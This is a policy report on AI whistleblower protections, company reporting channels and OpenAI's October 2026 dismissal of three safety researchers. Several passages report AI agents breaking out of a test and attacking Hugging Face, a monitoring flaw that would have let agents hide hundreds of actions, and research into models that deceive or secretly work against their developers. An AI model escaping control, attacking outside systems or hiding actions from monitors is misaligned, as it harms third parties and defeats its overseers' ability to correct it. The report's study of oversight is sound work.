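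Gitau and colleagues propose extending the bill to anyone who has access to an unreleased system under a written agreement. Developers mostly choose whether to admit outsiders, so they might respond by admitting fewer. A tester who breaks the agreed rules may deserve to lose access, as Sayidali and colleagues accept. The burden-shifting test for dismissals could distinguish such cases from retaliation, so the extension seems worth the risk, particularly if regulators come to require outside testing.

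The complaint about equity is partly that the bill leaves protection uncertain. The bill does not mention clawbacks, but it forbids discrimination "in any other manner" in the terms of employment or "post-employment". Taking back vested shares, or excluding a former employee from a tender offer, would plausibly break that rule. With an explicit ban, she would not have to litigate the question.

How much money she could recover is less clear. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put the median pay of Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. Suppose half of an engineer's pay is equity and she spends a year out of work. Twice her lost salary would be about $557,000, which only replaces the salary and equity she lost. If the court also counted the equity as back pay and doubled it too, she would receive more than $1.1 million.

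A California appeals court has held that stock options are not wages. Federal courts applying the bill would not have to follow that ruling, and they could also compensate a whistleblower for lost equity as damages. However, courts have often treated such losses as speculative. The uncertainty is greatest at unlisted companies, whose shares have no market price.

Staff on work visas may worry more about having to leave the country than about money. An engineer whose right to stay depends on her employer could have to leave long before the Labor Department decides her case. Gitau and colleagues propose renewable work authorisation of up to two years while the complaint is pending, but the bill does not provide for it.

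### Objections from employers and on security

Whistleblower protection has been less divisive than most AI legislation. The Institute for Law & AI found in 2025 that some industry figures who usually oppose regulation approved of it. The strongest objection is again the risk to secrets, and the bill addresses much of that risk by limiting who may receive a report. It would not protect an employee who took a model's weights to a competitor or a newspaper.

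The bill is weaker on how officials should handle what they receive. The Institute (LawAI) recommended a designated reporting channel, ideally at an agency with AI security experience. It later concluded that the bill met almost all of its recommendations, but the bill creates no such channel. An employee could take details of a dangerous capability to any of the 535 voting members of Congress, and few of their offices are likely to be equipped to keep that information secure. A secure reporting office would reduce this risk without weakening whistleblowers' legal protection.

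The bill protects only a "lawful act", and it does not extend the Defend Trade Secrets Act's immunity to reports of dangers that break no law. A company could therefore argue that an engineer who gave CISA secret test results had acted unlawfully and lost the bill's protection. A court might well reject that argument because it would defeat the bill's purpose, but Congress could remove the doubt by extending the immunity.

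Employers can also object that a worker who expects to be dismissed could file a report to protect herself. The bill lets the employer defend itself by proving with clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway, but that standard is demanding, and some companies would settle weak claims to avoid a trial.

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety, according to Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. If her complaints counted as protected reports under the bill, OpenAI would have to prove its explanation and could present its case to a jury.

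### The bill's path through Congress

Grassley introduced the bill with two other Republicans and three Democrats, including Chris Coons of Delaware. Coons expressed concern that technology companies know far more about their products' harms than regulators or the public (Office of Senator Coons, 2025). In June 2025, 22 organisations wrote to Bill Cassidy, who chaired the committee responsible for the bill, to support it (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). The bill was still pending a year later.

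In June 2026 Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill. On 14 July a Senate motion to begin debate on the bill failed because Democrats objected to the bill's funding level and to military action involving Iran, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The House passed its own version on 22 July, which included a programme for reporting AI incidents within the Defense Department.

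*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that lawmakers were still circulating language for the final defence bill at the end of November, much of it about AI chip exports. It is unclear whether the final text will include the whistleblower amendment.

The draft Great American AI Act, which two House members released on 4 June 2026, contained its own whistleblower protections. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that it would also have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, including the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. If the override had covered the employee provisions of California's SB 53, safety researchers there could have lost their anonymous reporting channel and the ban on contracts that silence them. In return, they would have had federal protection that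 did not require the reported risk to be catastrophic.

Its sponsors were Jay Obernolte, a Republican who also co-sponsored the House version of Grassley's bill, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. They later split the draft into separate bills. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act and that Obernolte hoped for a vote on a recombined package in December. By the end of November, Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only weaker state laws, and Obernolte had not agreed to her changes. It is uncertain which of these bills, if any, still contains the whistleblower protections.

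In late September 2026, according to Legal 500, Grassley tried to pass his original bill by unanimous consent before senators left to campaign, but the attempt failed. This procedure avoids a long debate, but any one senator can block it, as CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* explains.

Another AI bill had met the same obstacle earlier that month. According to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Senator Rand Paul blocked a proposal to require an emergency "kill switch" in advanced models because he feared its effects on everything from search engines to medicine. Grassley's bill would also apply across the economy, but it would not require any company to change a product.

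The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and every bill that has not passed by then lapses. Unless Congress puts the protections into the defence bill or another law in December, supporters will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, with 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate. Half of the bill's original Senate sponsors were Democrats, so the change of control need not hurt its chances. A new version could include the amendments that critics want, but it would still need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto.

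## Companies' own channels for raising concerns

Without a federal law, AI staff outside California depend largely on what their employers promise them. In October 2024, OpenAI became the first AI developer to publish its policy on raising concerns. Anthropic published part of its own in December 2025. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have kept theirs private.

Such promises are weaker than a statute. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) warns that a company policy creates an enforceable right only if its wording explicitly does so, and that at-will employment contracts usually preserve management's full discretion. An employee OpenAI fired in breach of its own policy would therefore probably need a law such as SB 53 to win in court.

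### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

OpenAI replaced its three-page policy with a 13-page version on 12 January 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). The table compares the new version with Anthropic's policy, as described in AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which scored a version from March 2026.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
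|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Employees, interns, contractors and anyone else providing services | Employees and directors, and apparently outside research partners |
| What they may report | Breaches of law or company policy, and any good-faith concern that a product could cause harm | Suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Who receives reports | Mainly the Compliance team | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the report is about that officer |
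| Anonymity | Yes, with two-way messages | Yes, with two-way messages |
| Feedback | For misconduct, a reply within two business days and an update within 30 days; for safety, notice when the review ends | No deadline found |
| Access to the board | If Compliance thinks it appropriate | No separate channel found for complaints about senior executives |
| Retaliation | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Outside disclosure | Any authority, without notice to OpenAI; the press only in limited cases under EU law | Regulators and AI safety bodies; no protection found for going to the press |

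Anthropic's policy is much narrower, covering only breaches of the company's own safety framework. Anthropic handles illegal conduct and other misconduct under policies it has not published. Changes to the framework also change what employees can report under the policy. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development, so a researcher who thinks the company should pause can no longer report its failure to do so as a breach of that pledge. At OpenAI, she could report the danger even if the company had followed every rule.

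Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, was the officer who received its reports in December 2025. Complaints about him go to the president, Daniela Amodei, another founder. This may work well for reporting a junior team's mistake, but it is a poor route for an employee who thinks the founders have together decided to ignore the framework.

OpenAI's definition of retaliation is fairly broad and includes isolating someone for raising a concern. It excludes "honest feedback or performance management", which is reasonable, but a manager who wanted to punish a critic would probably describe the punishment in those terms. OpenAI also treats leaks to the media as misconduct, along with taking documents out of its computer systems "unless protected by law", so a researcher who copies test results for California's attorney general has to be confident that the exception covers her.

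### One report at OpenAI

Suppose an OpenAI engineer had wanted to report the suspicious activity that preceded the attack on Hugging Face, after colleagues advised on 27 June 2026 that the test could continue.

OpenAI's policy would have encouraged her to argue with those colleagues first, because safety questions are often best settled by people who know the work. If they would not listen, she could have gone to Compliance at any time or written anonymously through the Integrity Line, and no manager could have stopped the report at this point. OpenAI introduced the Integrity Line, a reporting service managed by Compliance, in April 2024, and says it cannot use the line's metadata to identify her.

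The next step would have been to classify the report. OpenAI treats violations of law and intentional violations of its safety policies as misconduct, which an investigator examines by collecting documents and interviewing people. Other safety concerns go to a review that OpenAI says is not a formal investigation. An accidental breach of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for dangerous capabilities, would normally go to this review. The engineer would therefore have done better to describe the activity as a breach of SB 53, if she had grounds to, because that law requires OpenAI to follow its published framework.

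If Compliance had treated her report as a safety concern, it would have consulted experts and checked whether the right people were making the decision with enough information, but it would not have had to judge the decision itself. It could have closed the matter if it found that the appropriate staff were already dealing with it. The policy does not require the experts to come from outside the team that ran the test.

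Compliance and the experts it consults could instead have chosen to send the report to senior leadership, the internal Safety Advisory Group, or the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. A report that went only to senior leadership could have stopped with an executive who wanted the test to continue. Even the Safety Advisory Group might not have prevented this, because OpenAI's leaders can override it. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove that power. The engineer would have heard when the review ended, but AIWI found no way for her to appeal or to take the matter to the committee herself.

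A misconduct report would have followed a different route. OpenAI checks for conflicts of interest before assigning an investigator, who typically comes from Compliance, Employee Relations, Security or Security Legal. Company lawyers could therefore have led the inquiry and concluded that nobody had broken a rule. The investigator reports to "the appropriate manager for alignment on outcome", which gives that manager a chance to weaken the response. OpenAI may tell the board's Audit Committee if the allegations are serious enough.

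The legal department has less control than under the 2024 policy, under which it ran much of the process. But OpenAI has not published whether Compliance answers to the general counsel, so outsiders can't tell how much has changed. AIWI also points out that OpenAI has not promised to waive attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential legal advice from disclosure in court. If the company later fired the engineer, its lawyers might use the privilege to withhold discussions of her report.

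Time would have been another problem. AIWI and the Future of Life Institute credit OpenAI for its deadlines, but the policy lists them under misconduct and gives none for safety concerns. Even if the deadlines had applied, the 30-day update would have been due on 27 July, after the agents had attacked Hugging Face. SB 53 would have required OpenAI to show its directors a qualifying report from a covered employee, whatever Compliance decided, but only once a quarter.

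### What Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published

Google DeepMind relies on Google's public code of conduct, which covers employees and contractors, lists ways to raise concerns and forbids retaliation. Google described its whistleblowing policy in more detail to the Future of Life Institute, including protection for reports of breaches of its safety framework, but has not published the policy. The institute's index gave Google full marks for a separate channel for complaints about executives, and none for anonymous two-way reporting.

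Meta's code of conduct refers to a whistleblower policy that only the people it covers can read. Meta has published its harassment policy and the address of its reporting line, and its code describes how it investigates reports. In its answers to the institute in 2026, Meta said it was drawing up separate rules for AI. Under these, staff could report breaches of Meta's safety framework or a catastrophic danger, anonymously if they wished. Every report would go to an internal governance function, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk. The last two are responsible for the models, and the chief AI officer is perhaps the executive with the most to lose from a delay.

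xAI has published the least. It has stated that staff may warn government agencies about imminent threats to public safety, and it described some of its internal process in a survey in late 2025. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked in an earlier survey why the policy was private, xAI answered that it applied only to xAI's employees. That is hardly a reason, since OpenAI's policy also applies only to people who work for OpenAI. xAI did not answer the 2026 survey.

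### Outside ratings

AIWI assessed OpenAI's 2024 policy against Transparency International's principles for internal reporting systems and the EU's whistleblower directive, with help from lawyers and scholars. It then checked the 2026 version and found that OpenAI had at least partly met eight of its 13 recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical. OpenAI says it had started the revision before it received AIWI's findings, so AIWI may deserve only some of the credit. The assessment is preliminary and covers only the policy's text. OpenAI might, for example, send its directors regular figures on reports without saying so in the policy.

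The Future of Life Institute used 29 criteria, drawn from the same EU directive, an international standard and business guidelines, with additions for AI. It scored each from 0 to 10 and gave 0 where it found no information. The results for five American developers, from the July 2026 index, were:

| | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels and coverage | 8 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
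| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Investigation | 3 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Governance and quality checks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| AI safety provisions | 10 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| Overall | 5.7 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

The small differences between the top scores mean very little. OpenAI received 0 for anonymous two-way reporting, although under its policy Compliance can exchange messages with people who remain anonymous. Full marks on that criterion would raise its overall score from 5.4 to 5.6, almost level with Anthropic's. Anthropic's score is also based on a policy that covers one kind of report, while OpenAI's policy covers nearly all kinds.

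Google's score of 5.6 depends heavily on the company's own description of a policy that outsiders can't read. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume they are true. The index also isn't a fully independent check on AIWI's assessment, because AIWI supported the institute's research on these policies. Both organisations campaign for stronger safeguards, though both have also praised companies.

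The institute called Meta's policy scores reasonable but said that the company's treatment of critics undermined them. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook policy director, published a memoir critical of the company, and Meta obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that bars her from promoting the book or disparaging Meta. She faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. An AI researcher at Meta could reasonably conclude from this that the company enforces its non-disparagement agreements, even though the book is not about the safety of Meta's AI models.

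The institute's record of past cases mixes allegations with findings. One entry for Google concerns Victoria Woodall, a sales employee who claimed that the company retaliated against her for reporting a manager. A British employment judge dismissed all three of her claims.

### Do staff trust the channels?

AIWI claims to have evidence that many AI employees do not know, understand or trust their employers' policies. AIWI and Coventry University have also designed an anonymous survey for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The questions cover what concerns people know of, what stops them from speaking up and which channels they would use. AIWI was still collecting answers in June 2026 and had not published results or a sample size.

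The results will need caution because people who answer a whistleblower group's survey are probably more worried than their colleagues. AIWI has also promised not to rank companies, so the survey may not show whether OpenAI's staff trust their channel more than xAI's do. A company could get a better answer by surveying its whole workforce anonymously. The Future of Life Institute suggests that at least 70% of staff should agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. Its entries on the nine developers do not record any company publishing such a survey.

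### Whom the channels serve

The nonprofit National Whistleblower Center advises insiders to generally avoid internal channels, especially if company lawyers handle the reports. Those lawyers must act in the company's interest and don't have to tell the government what they learn.

AIWI cites two figures from the SEC that seem to support this advice. About 75% of successful SEC whistleblowers had reported internally first, but people who had done so accounted for 95% of documented retaliation cases. The two figures describe different groups. If they described the same one, people who reported internally would suffer retaliation about six times as often as those who did not. A company can also hardly punish someone for a confidential tip it never hears about. The figures are good evidence that employees are in danger when their employer knows they complained, but weaker evidence that internal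 channels fail to fix problems. That danger is a reason to use an anonymous channel or see a lawyer first.

The case for internal channels is that they reach the people who can fix a problem soonest. An employee can also show colleagues confidential results that she could not safely show a journalist. OpenAI still forbids current and former staff to reveal trade secrets except in legally protected disclosures, and cites national security as a reason. The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and others had lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets, although Anthropic later supported SB 53. A company that makes this argument has particular reason to show that its own channel works. But when AIWI asked AI companies to publish their policies, one that it has not named sent it a cease-and-desist letter.

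Experience outside AI is mixed. In Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, a journalist who has worked with many whistleblowers wrote that almost all of them had tried an official channel before approaching the media. This suggests that employees prefer to raise problems inside the company, and that the channels failed these people. But employees whose companies fixed the problem have no reason to call a journalist, so the journalist would rarely meet them.

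The usefulness of an internal report depends largely on whether the company's leaders already know about the problem. If a team has hidden a bad test result from them, reporting it internally may be the fastest remedy, but if they know about the result and have decided to release the model anyway, they mainly learn who disagrees. AIWI advises insiders to consider this question before they report anything.

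### The missing evidence

Companies could settle much of this argument by publishing data on how people use their channels. Useful figures would include the number of safety reports, the share that were anonymous, how long reviews took, how many led to a change such as a repeated test or a delayed release, and how many reporters later complained of retaliation. A count alone would not be enough, since a company with no reports might have no problems, or its employees might not trust the channel. An outside auditor would also need to read a sample of closed cases and interview the people who reported them.

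None of the nine developers in the July 2026 index publishes such figures, and all scored 0 for both measuring effectiveness and independent certification. Anthropic has come closest. It has promised to monitor compliance with its policy through internal and external reviews, and it once informally shared some usage information during a review of its safety framework with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. AIWI says that regular publication would make Anthropic the first AI company to reach this level of openness.

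Other large companies, including Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens, already publish annual whistleblowing statistics, according to the Future of Life Institute. These totals need not reveal anything about a model, so trade secrets are a poor reason to withhold them. A better objection is that very small numbers could expose someone, for example if a company reported one complaint about one test. The company could avoid this by combining several years or publishing ranges.

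## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI said it had dismissed three employees for mishandling sensitive information. Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on making its models safe, believe the company was punishing them for that work. OpenAI's published policy forbids retaliation, and the company denies retaliating. Nobody outside the company is known to have examined the investigation that led to the dismissals.

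### What METR was doing at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face in July, the company let three outside researchers investigate. Two came from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI first gave them two days on site and then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They had so much material to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Even so, much of what the public knows about the scale of the attack comes from their report in late August. Korbak was their main technical contact at OpenAI.

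METR and Redwood also tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the strict terms of the test, which ran from 21 July to 11 August. OpenAI gave the two researchers internal code and documents, but staff accompanied them and their company-issued devices never left the building. The researchers found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which the company could remove sensitive details.

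On 12 September, Altman endorsed the idea of giving independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 22 September, OpenAI published principles for assessors, which included giving the company time to fix problems before assessors publish their findings (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The dismissals became public on 1 October.

### The three dismissals

OpenAI did not name the employees in its statement of 1 October. It said an investigation had confirmed that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", and denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. The Wall Street Journal identified the three and reported that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. The Free Press Journal, which relayed the story, noted that the reports did not specify the information or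 the organisation.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026) reproduces the account of Korbak, who worked on OpenAI's safety team. He says the head of safety called him into a meeting and told him that the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. According to Korbak, OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR but did not tell him which messages it meant or put anything in writing. He answered that talking to METR was his job. He believes OpenAI actually fired him because he had spent months warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its models' reasoning.

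Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and researchers read this "chain of thought" for signs of misbehaviour. Some newer designs make the reasoning harder to read. Balesni, who worked on alignment (making models act as people intend), was trying to get AI developers to agree to keep model reasoning readable. He had also worked on the Hugging Face investigation. He says OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies doing. The researchers' letter, as quoted by Financial Express, says that he consulted his managers throughout and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. The letter also says that he had support from board members and executives.

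Wang also worked on alignment, and had coined the term "pacing" for slowing the development of the most advanced models so that safety work can catch up. By her account, OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email inbox, and its complaint did not involve METR. Wang replied that OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. According to Wang, the department did not do so, her phone showed the executive's messages mixed in with her own, and she opened a sensitive one by mistake. She said she told the executive immediately and asked IT again to remove her access.

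### The letter and OpenAI's reply

On 8 October the three published a letter to members of OpenAI's board and its safety bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee. They wrote that they had acted within the working norms of the time and that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they also denied being the source of an article in The Information about designs in OpenAI's latest models that are harder to monitor.

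The letter asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors, to preserve the ability to monitor its models, and to let its researchers keep talking to the rest of the field. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, highlighted a further request, for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Such rules would be useful whoever is right about the dismissals, because staff who don't know what is allowed will tend to avoid even some work that is permitted.

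OpenAI answered the next day in a statement that CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reports alongside the letter. The company said the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". It described fierce internal debate about safety as normal and welcome, promised to remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. A research leader had already told staff that OpenAI strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations.

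If Wang's account is complete, she made the kind of good-faith mistake that OpenAI says it forgives, so either OpenAI believes she did something more or its promise did not apply to her. OpenAI told NPR that all three had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). It has not said publicly which rules it believes they broke, what information was involved, who, if anyone, received it, when this happened, or what the further breach of trust was.

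The researchers' account, as the press has reported it, also rests mainly on their word. Wang's requests to IT, her message to the executive and Balesni's exchanges with his managers should have left records, but news reports have not reproduced any. OpenAI presumably holds these records, and its restrictions on taking documents out of its systems may have left the three no safe way to keep copies. Balesni invited OpenAI to write to them with any specific concerns and predicted that it would not.

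### Why the case is hard to judge

Outside evaluators need to learn things the company has not thought to tell them. METR could not ask for a log it did not know existed, and a contact who passed on only approved files would have been of limited use. The letter says Korbak communicated with the evaluators partly to build trust during the investigation, which plausibly meant explaining how OpenAI's systems worked and where to look.

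But OpenAI also has secrets that an outside evaluator could leak. CNA cites a Reuters report that AI companies fear evaluators' staff will take proprietary information to rivals. METR also works with OpenAI's competitors, so a careless remark about a new model design could do real damage even if everyone meant well. METR (2026) noted that it had evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, under a non-disclosure agreement, and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. Such an agreement makes a leak less likely, but it does not authorise an individual employee to share whatever he likes with METR.

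OpenAI accuses the three of going outside established procedures, while they say they followed the norms of the time. Both could be true. According to the letter, the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and OpenAI was writing policies for it as it went along. If a written rule required approval for every document METR saw, but everyone on the investigation just answered METR's questions in the rush after the attack, Korbak could have broken the rule while doing what his colleagues did. Whether he deserved dismissal would then depend on what his managers knew and whether the others kept their jobs.

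The circumstances do not establish OpenAI's motive either. All three had publicly criticised the industry a few weeks earlier. The Standard quotes a 10 September post in which Balesni said AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Wang had responded to the resignation of Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon by warning about the speed of development. Korbak wrote on 11 September that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that it allowed him to say so. OpenAI can fairly cite this as evidence of tolerance. Its critics can answer that the dismissals came three weeks later, and that a company wanting to get rid of prominent critics would look for a breach of the rules instead of admitting its reason.

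METR knows what Korbak told it, so it could clear up part of the dispute, but it declined to comment to NPR. Its silence is not evidence for either account, because METR may be bound by confidentiality and needs OpenAI's cooperation for future work.

OpenAI may have good reasons to say so little. Mowshowitz, who is generally sceptical of the company's account, acknowledges legal, ethical and practical obstacles to publishing the details of a dismissal. With the researchers' consent, OpenAI could still let an independent lawyer read the file and publish a short conclusion. That would protect secrets and let the remaining staff know whether they have anything to fear.

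### How the law would treat the dismissals

To win a retaliation claim, the three would have to show that they made a protected report and that it contributed to their dismissal.

Korbak very probably qualifies as a covered employee under SB 53, since he belonged to the safety team and helped investigate an actual loss of control. Balesni also has a good argument, because reading a model's reasoning is one way to catch it deceiving its developer. Wang's position is less certain. She worked on alignment, but a court would ask whether her own duties included managing the risk of critical safety incidents.

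They would have more difficulty showing that the recipient qualified, because SB 53 protects reports only to officials and to certain people inside the company, and METR's researchers are neither. If OpenAI dismissed Korbak purely for being too frank with METR, the dismissal might be lawful under SB 53, even if his frankness helped METR uncover a danger. Senator Grassley's proposed federal bill would not change this, because it does not list outside evaluators as recipients either. Neither measure protects posts on X.

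Korbak would do better to rely on what he told his superiors about monitoring. His superiors are permitted recipients, and the executives with whom Balesni discussed his work very likely are too. But a warning that models are becoming harder to monitor may be too general to count as a "specific and substantial danger" arising from a catastrophic risk. Korbak's claim would be stronger if he had told a manager that a particular model could escape its developer's control and cause deaths on the scale the law requires, or that OpenAI was breaking its own published safety framework. The published accounts do not show whether he did.

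If one of the three proved that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, the burden of proof would shift to OpenAI. The company would then need to explain what set these three apart, because it has said publicly that many of its researchers work productively with outside organisations and that it forgives honest mistakes. An inbox log would be strong evidence for OpenAI if it showed that Wang had read many of the executive's messages, but it would support her if it showed one message opened for a few seconds. The three could not use their letter of 8 October to prove causation, because they wrote it after their dismissal.

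### Two earlier disputes

OpenAI had dismissed a safety researcher over an alleged leak before. In April 2024, it reportedly fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov after an internal investigation, according to Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner was on the superalignment team, and Izmailov had previously been on it. It was unclear at the time what they were accused of leaking.

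Aschenbrenner later gave his side in an interview, which Mowshowitz summarised in *OpenAI #8*. He had written a memo warning that OpenAI needed to protect its model weights and research secrets from espionage, particularly by the Chinese Communist Party. After a major security incident he shared the memo with the board, and human resources gave him an official warning for it. He says that before dismissing him, the company questioned him at length about his views on safety and his team's loyalty. The leak it cited was a brainstorming document he had sent to outside researchers some months earlier. But he also says OpenAI told him it was firing him, rather than warning him again, because of the security memo.

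If that is accurate, Aschenbrenner would have had a better claim under today's law than Korbak appears to have. He took his concern to the board, which has authority over everyone at the company, and SB 53 treats some thefts of model weights as critical safety incidents. He would still have had to connect the security weakness to a catastrophic risk. In 2024 SB 53 did not exist, and warning about weak security did not necessarily mean reporting a violation of law.

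In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had raised concerns about child safety. The company accused her of sexual discrimination, which she denies, rather than of a leak. No public finding supports either account, and such allegations are hard for outsiders to test because the evidence is usually private conversations and complaints.

Former employees see a pattern. Mowshowitz quotes former OpenAI employee Girish Sastry as saying that the company gives vague explanations and expects people to forget the story. In each case, the person had pressed OpenAI on safety or security and disputed the reason given for the dismissal, and no independent body examined that reason. In Aschenbrenner's case and two of the three from October 2026, the company also objected to contact with outside researchers.

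The dismissals are weaker evidence of retaliation than they look. Safety staff are paid to raise concerns, so almost any of them OpenAI dismissed, for whatever reason, would have raised one recently. They also work with outside researchers more than most employees do, which gives them more chances to break the rules on sharing information. Undisputed dismissals, meanwhile, seldom make the news. To find out whether OpenAI treats its critics more harshly, one would need to know how many other employees broke the same rules and what happened to them. OpenAI could produce those figures but has not.

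### Events up to December 2026

OpenAI's current staff said almost nothing in public about the dismissals, and in October Mowshowitz found that they had not commented at all. Their silence could mean that they were frightened, as the three had warned, or that they did not know the facts or thought OpenAI was right. Wang wrote that staff were hearing vague rumours meant to discredit the three. Another former employee, Pamela Mishkin, warned people at every AI developer that they could lose their jobs at any moment.

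No lawsuit by Wang, Korbak or Balesni was widely known by early December. This is weak evidence about the strength of their claims, because people often negotiate before suing and may have to go to private arbitration. Engadget reported that the dismissals had drawn lawmakers' attention, but no regulator is publicly known to have opened an inquiry into the dismissals. The Federal Trade Commission's wider investigation of safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic had become public the day before OpenAI's first statement.

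California's suit over the Hugging Face attack, which Bonta filed on 16 November, could still reveal some of the facts. According to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), he blamed the attack on an internal culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The claims it describes concern OpenAI's testing, not its treatment of staff. But Korbak and Balesni both worked on the investigation of the attack, so they would be obvious witnesses to the company's response.

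The three had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to break with METR, but it did not. In October METR published proposals for further assessments, including one that would give its researchers nearly the same access as an employee studying the same questions. On 16 November, the day California sued, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR and three other organisations.

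### The White House accord and the new assessors

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence two days before the company's first statement about the dismissals. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI also signed. The accord is voluntary, although President Trump called it "morally binding". One of its four commitments is that each company will work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator.

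In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a Fortune opinion article written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, Koch (2026) argued that such promises are not enough, because OpenAI had agreed to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for allegedly doing so. The three also criticized OpenAI for disclosing the Hugging Face attack only after Hugging Face announced the breach, and for keeping quiet about at least one other incident for weeks. They argued that a voluntary arrangement lets a company share what it wants and hide the rest. They say in the article that they help AI whistleblowers, and Koch founded AIWI, so they already had a settled view of what the law should be.

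Their contrast between the promise and the dismissals is a little too simple. A bank that opens its books to an auditor may still dismiss a clerk who gives the auditor customers' passwords, and OpenAI says that it fired the three for breaking its rules, not for cooperating with METR. But the argument against self-policing does not depend on the researchers being right. Even if OpenAI had an excellent reason, the public has to take the company's word for it, and so do colleagues deciding how much they dare tell an evaluator. A regulator with the power to see the file could have told them whether the dismissals were justified.

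OpenAI's answer has been to point to the assessors. In its November announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, it said the assessments also support its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out much of what the four organisations will do:

- Apollo Research will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months, to study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
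- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error, and expects to test its monitoring system again.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of alignment.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

This is much more than six days on site. Apollo can publish findings that OpenAI dislikes, and if the company removes confidential evidence, Apollo may explain how this affects its conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme for these reasons but concluded that it falls short of employee-like access. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. Korbak called Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

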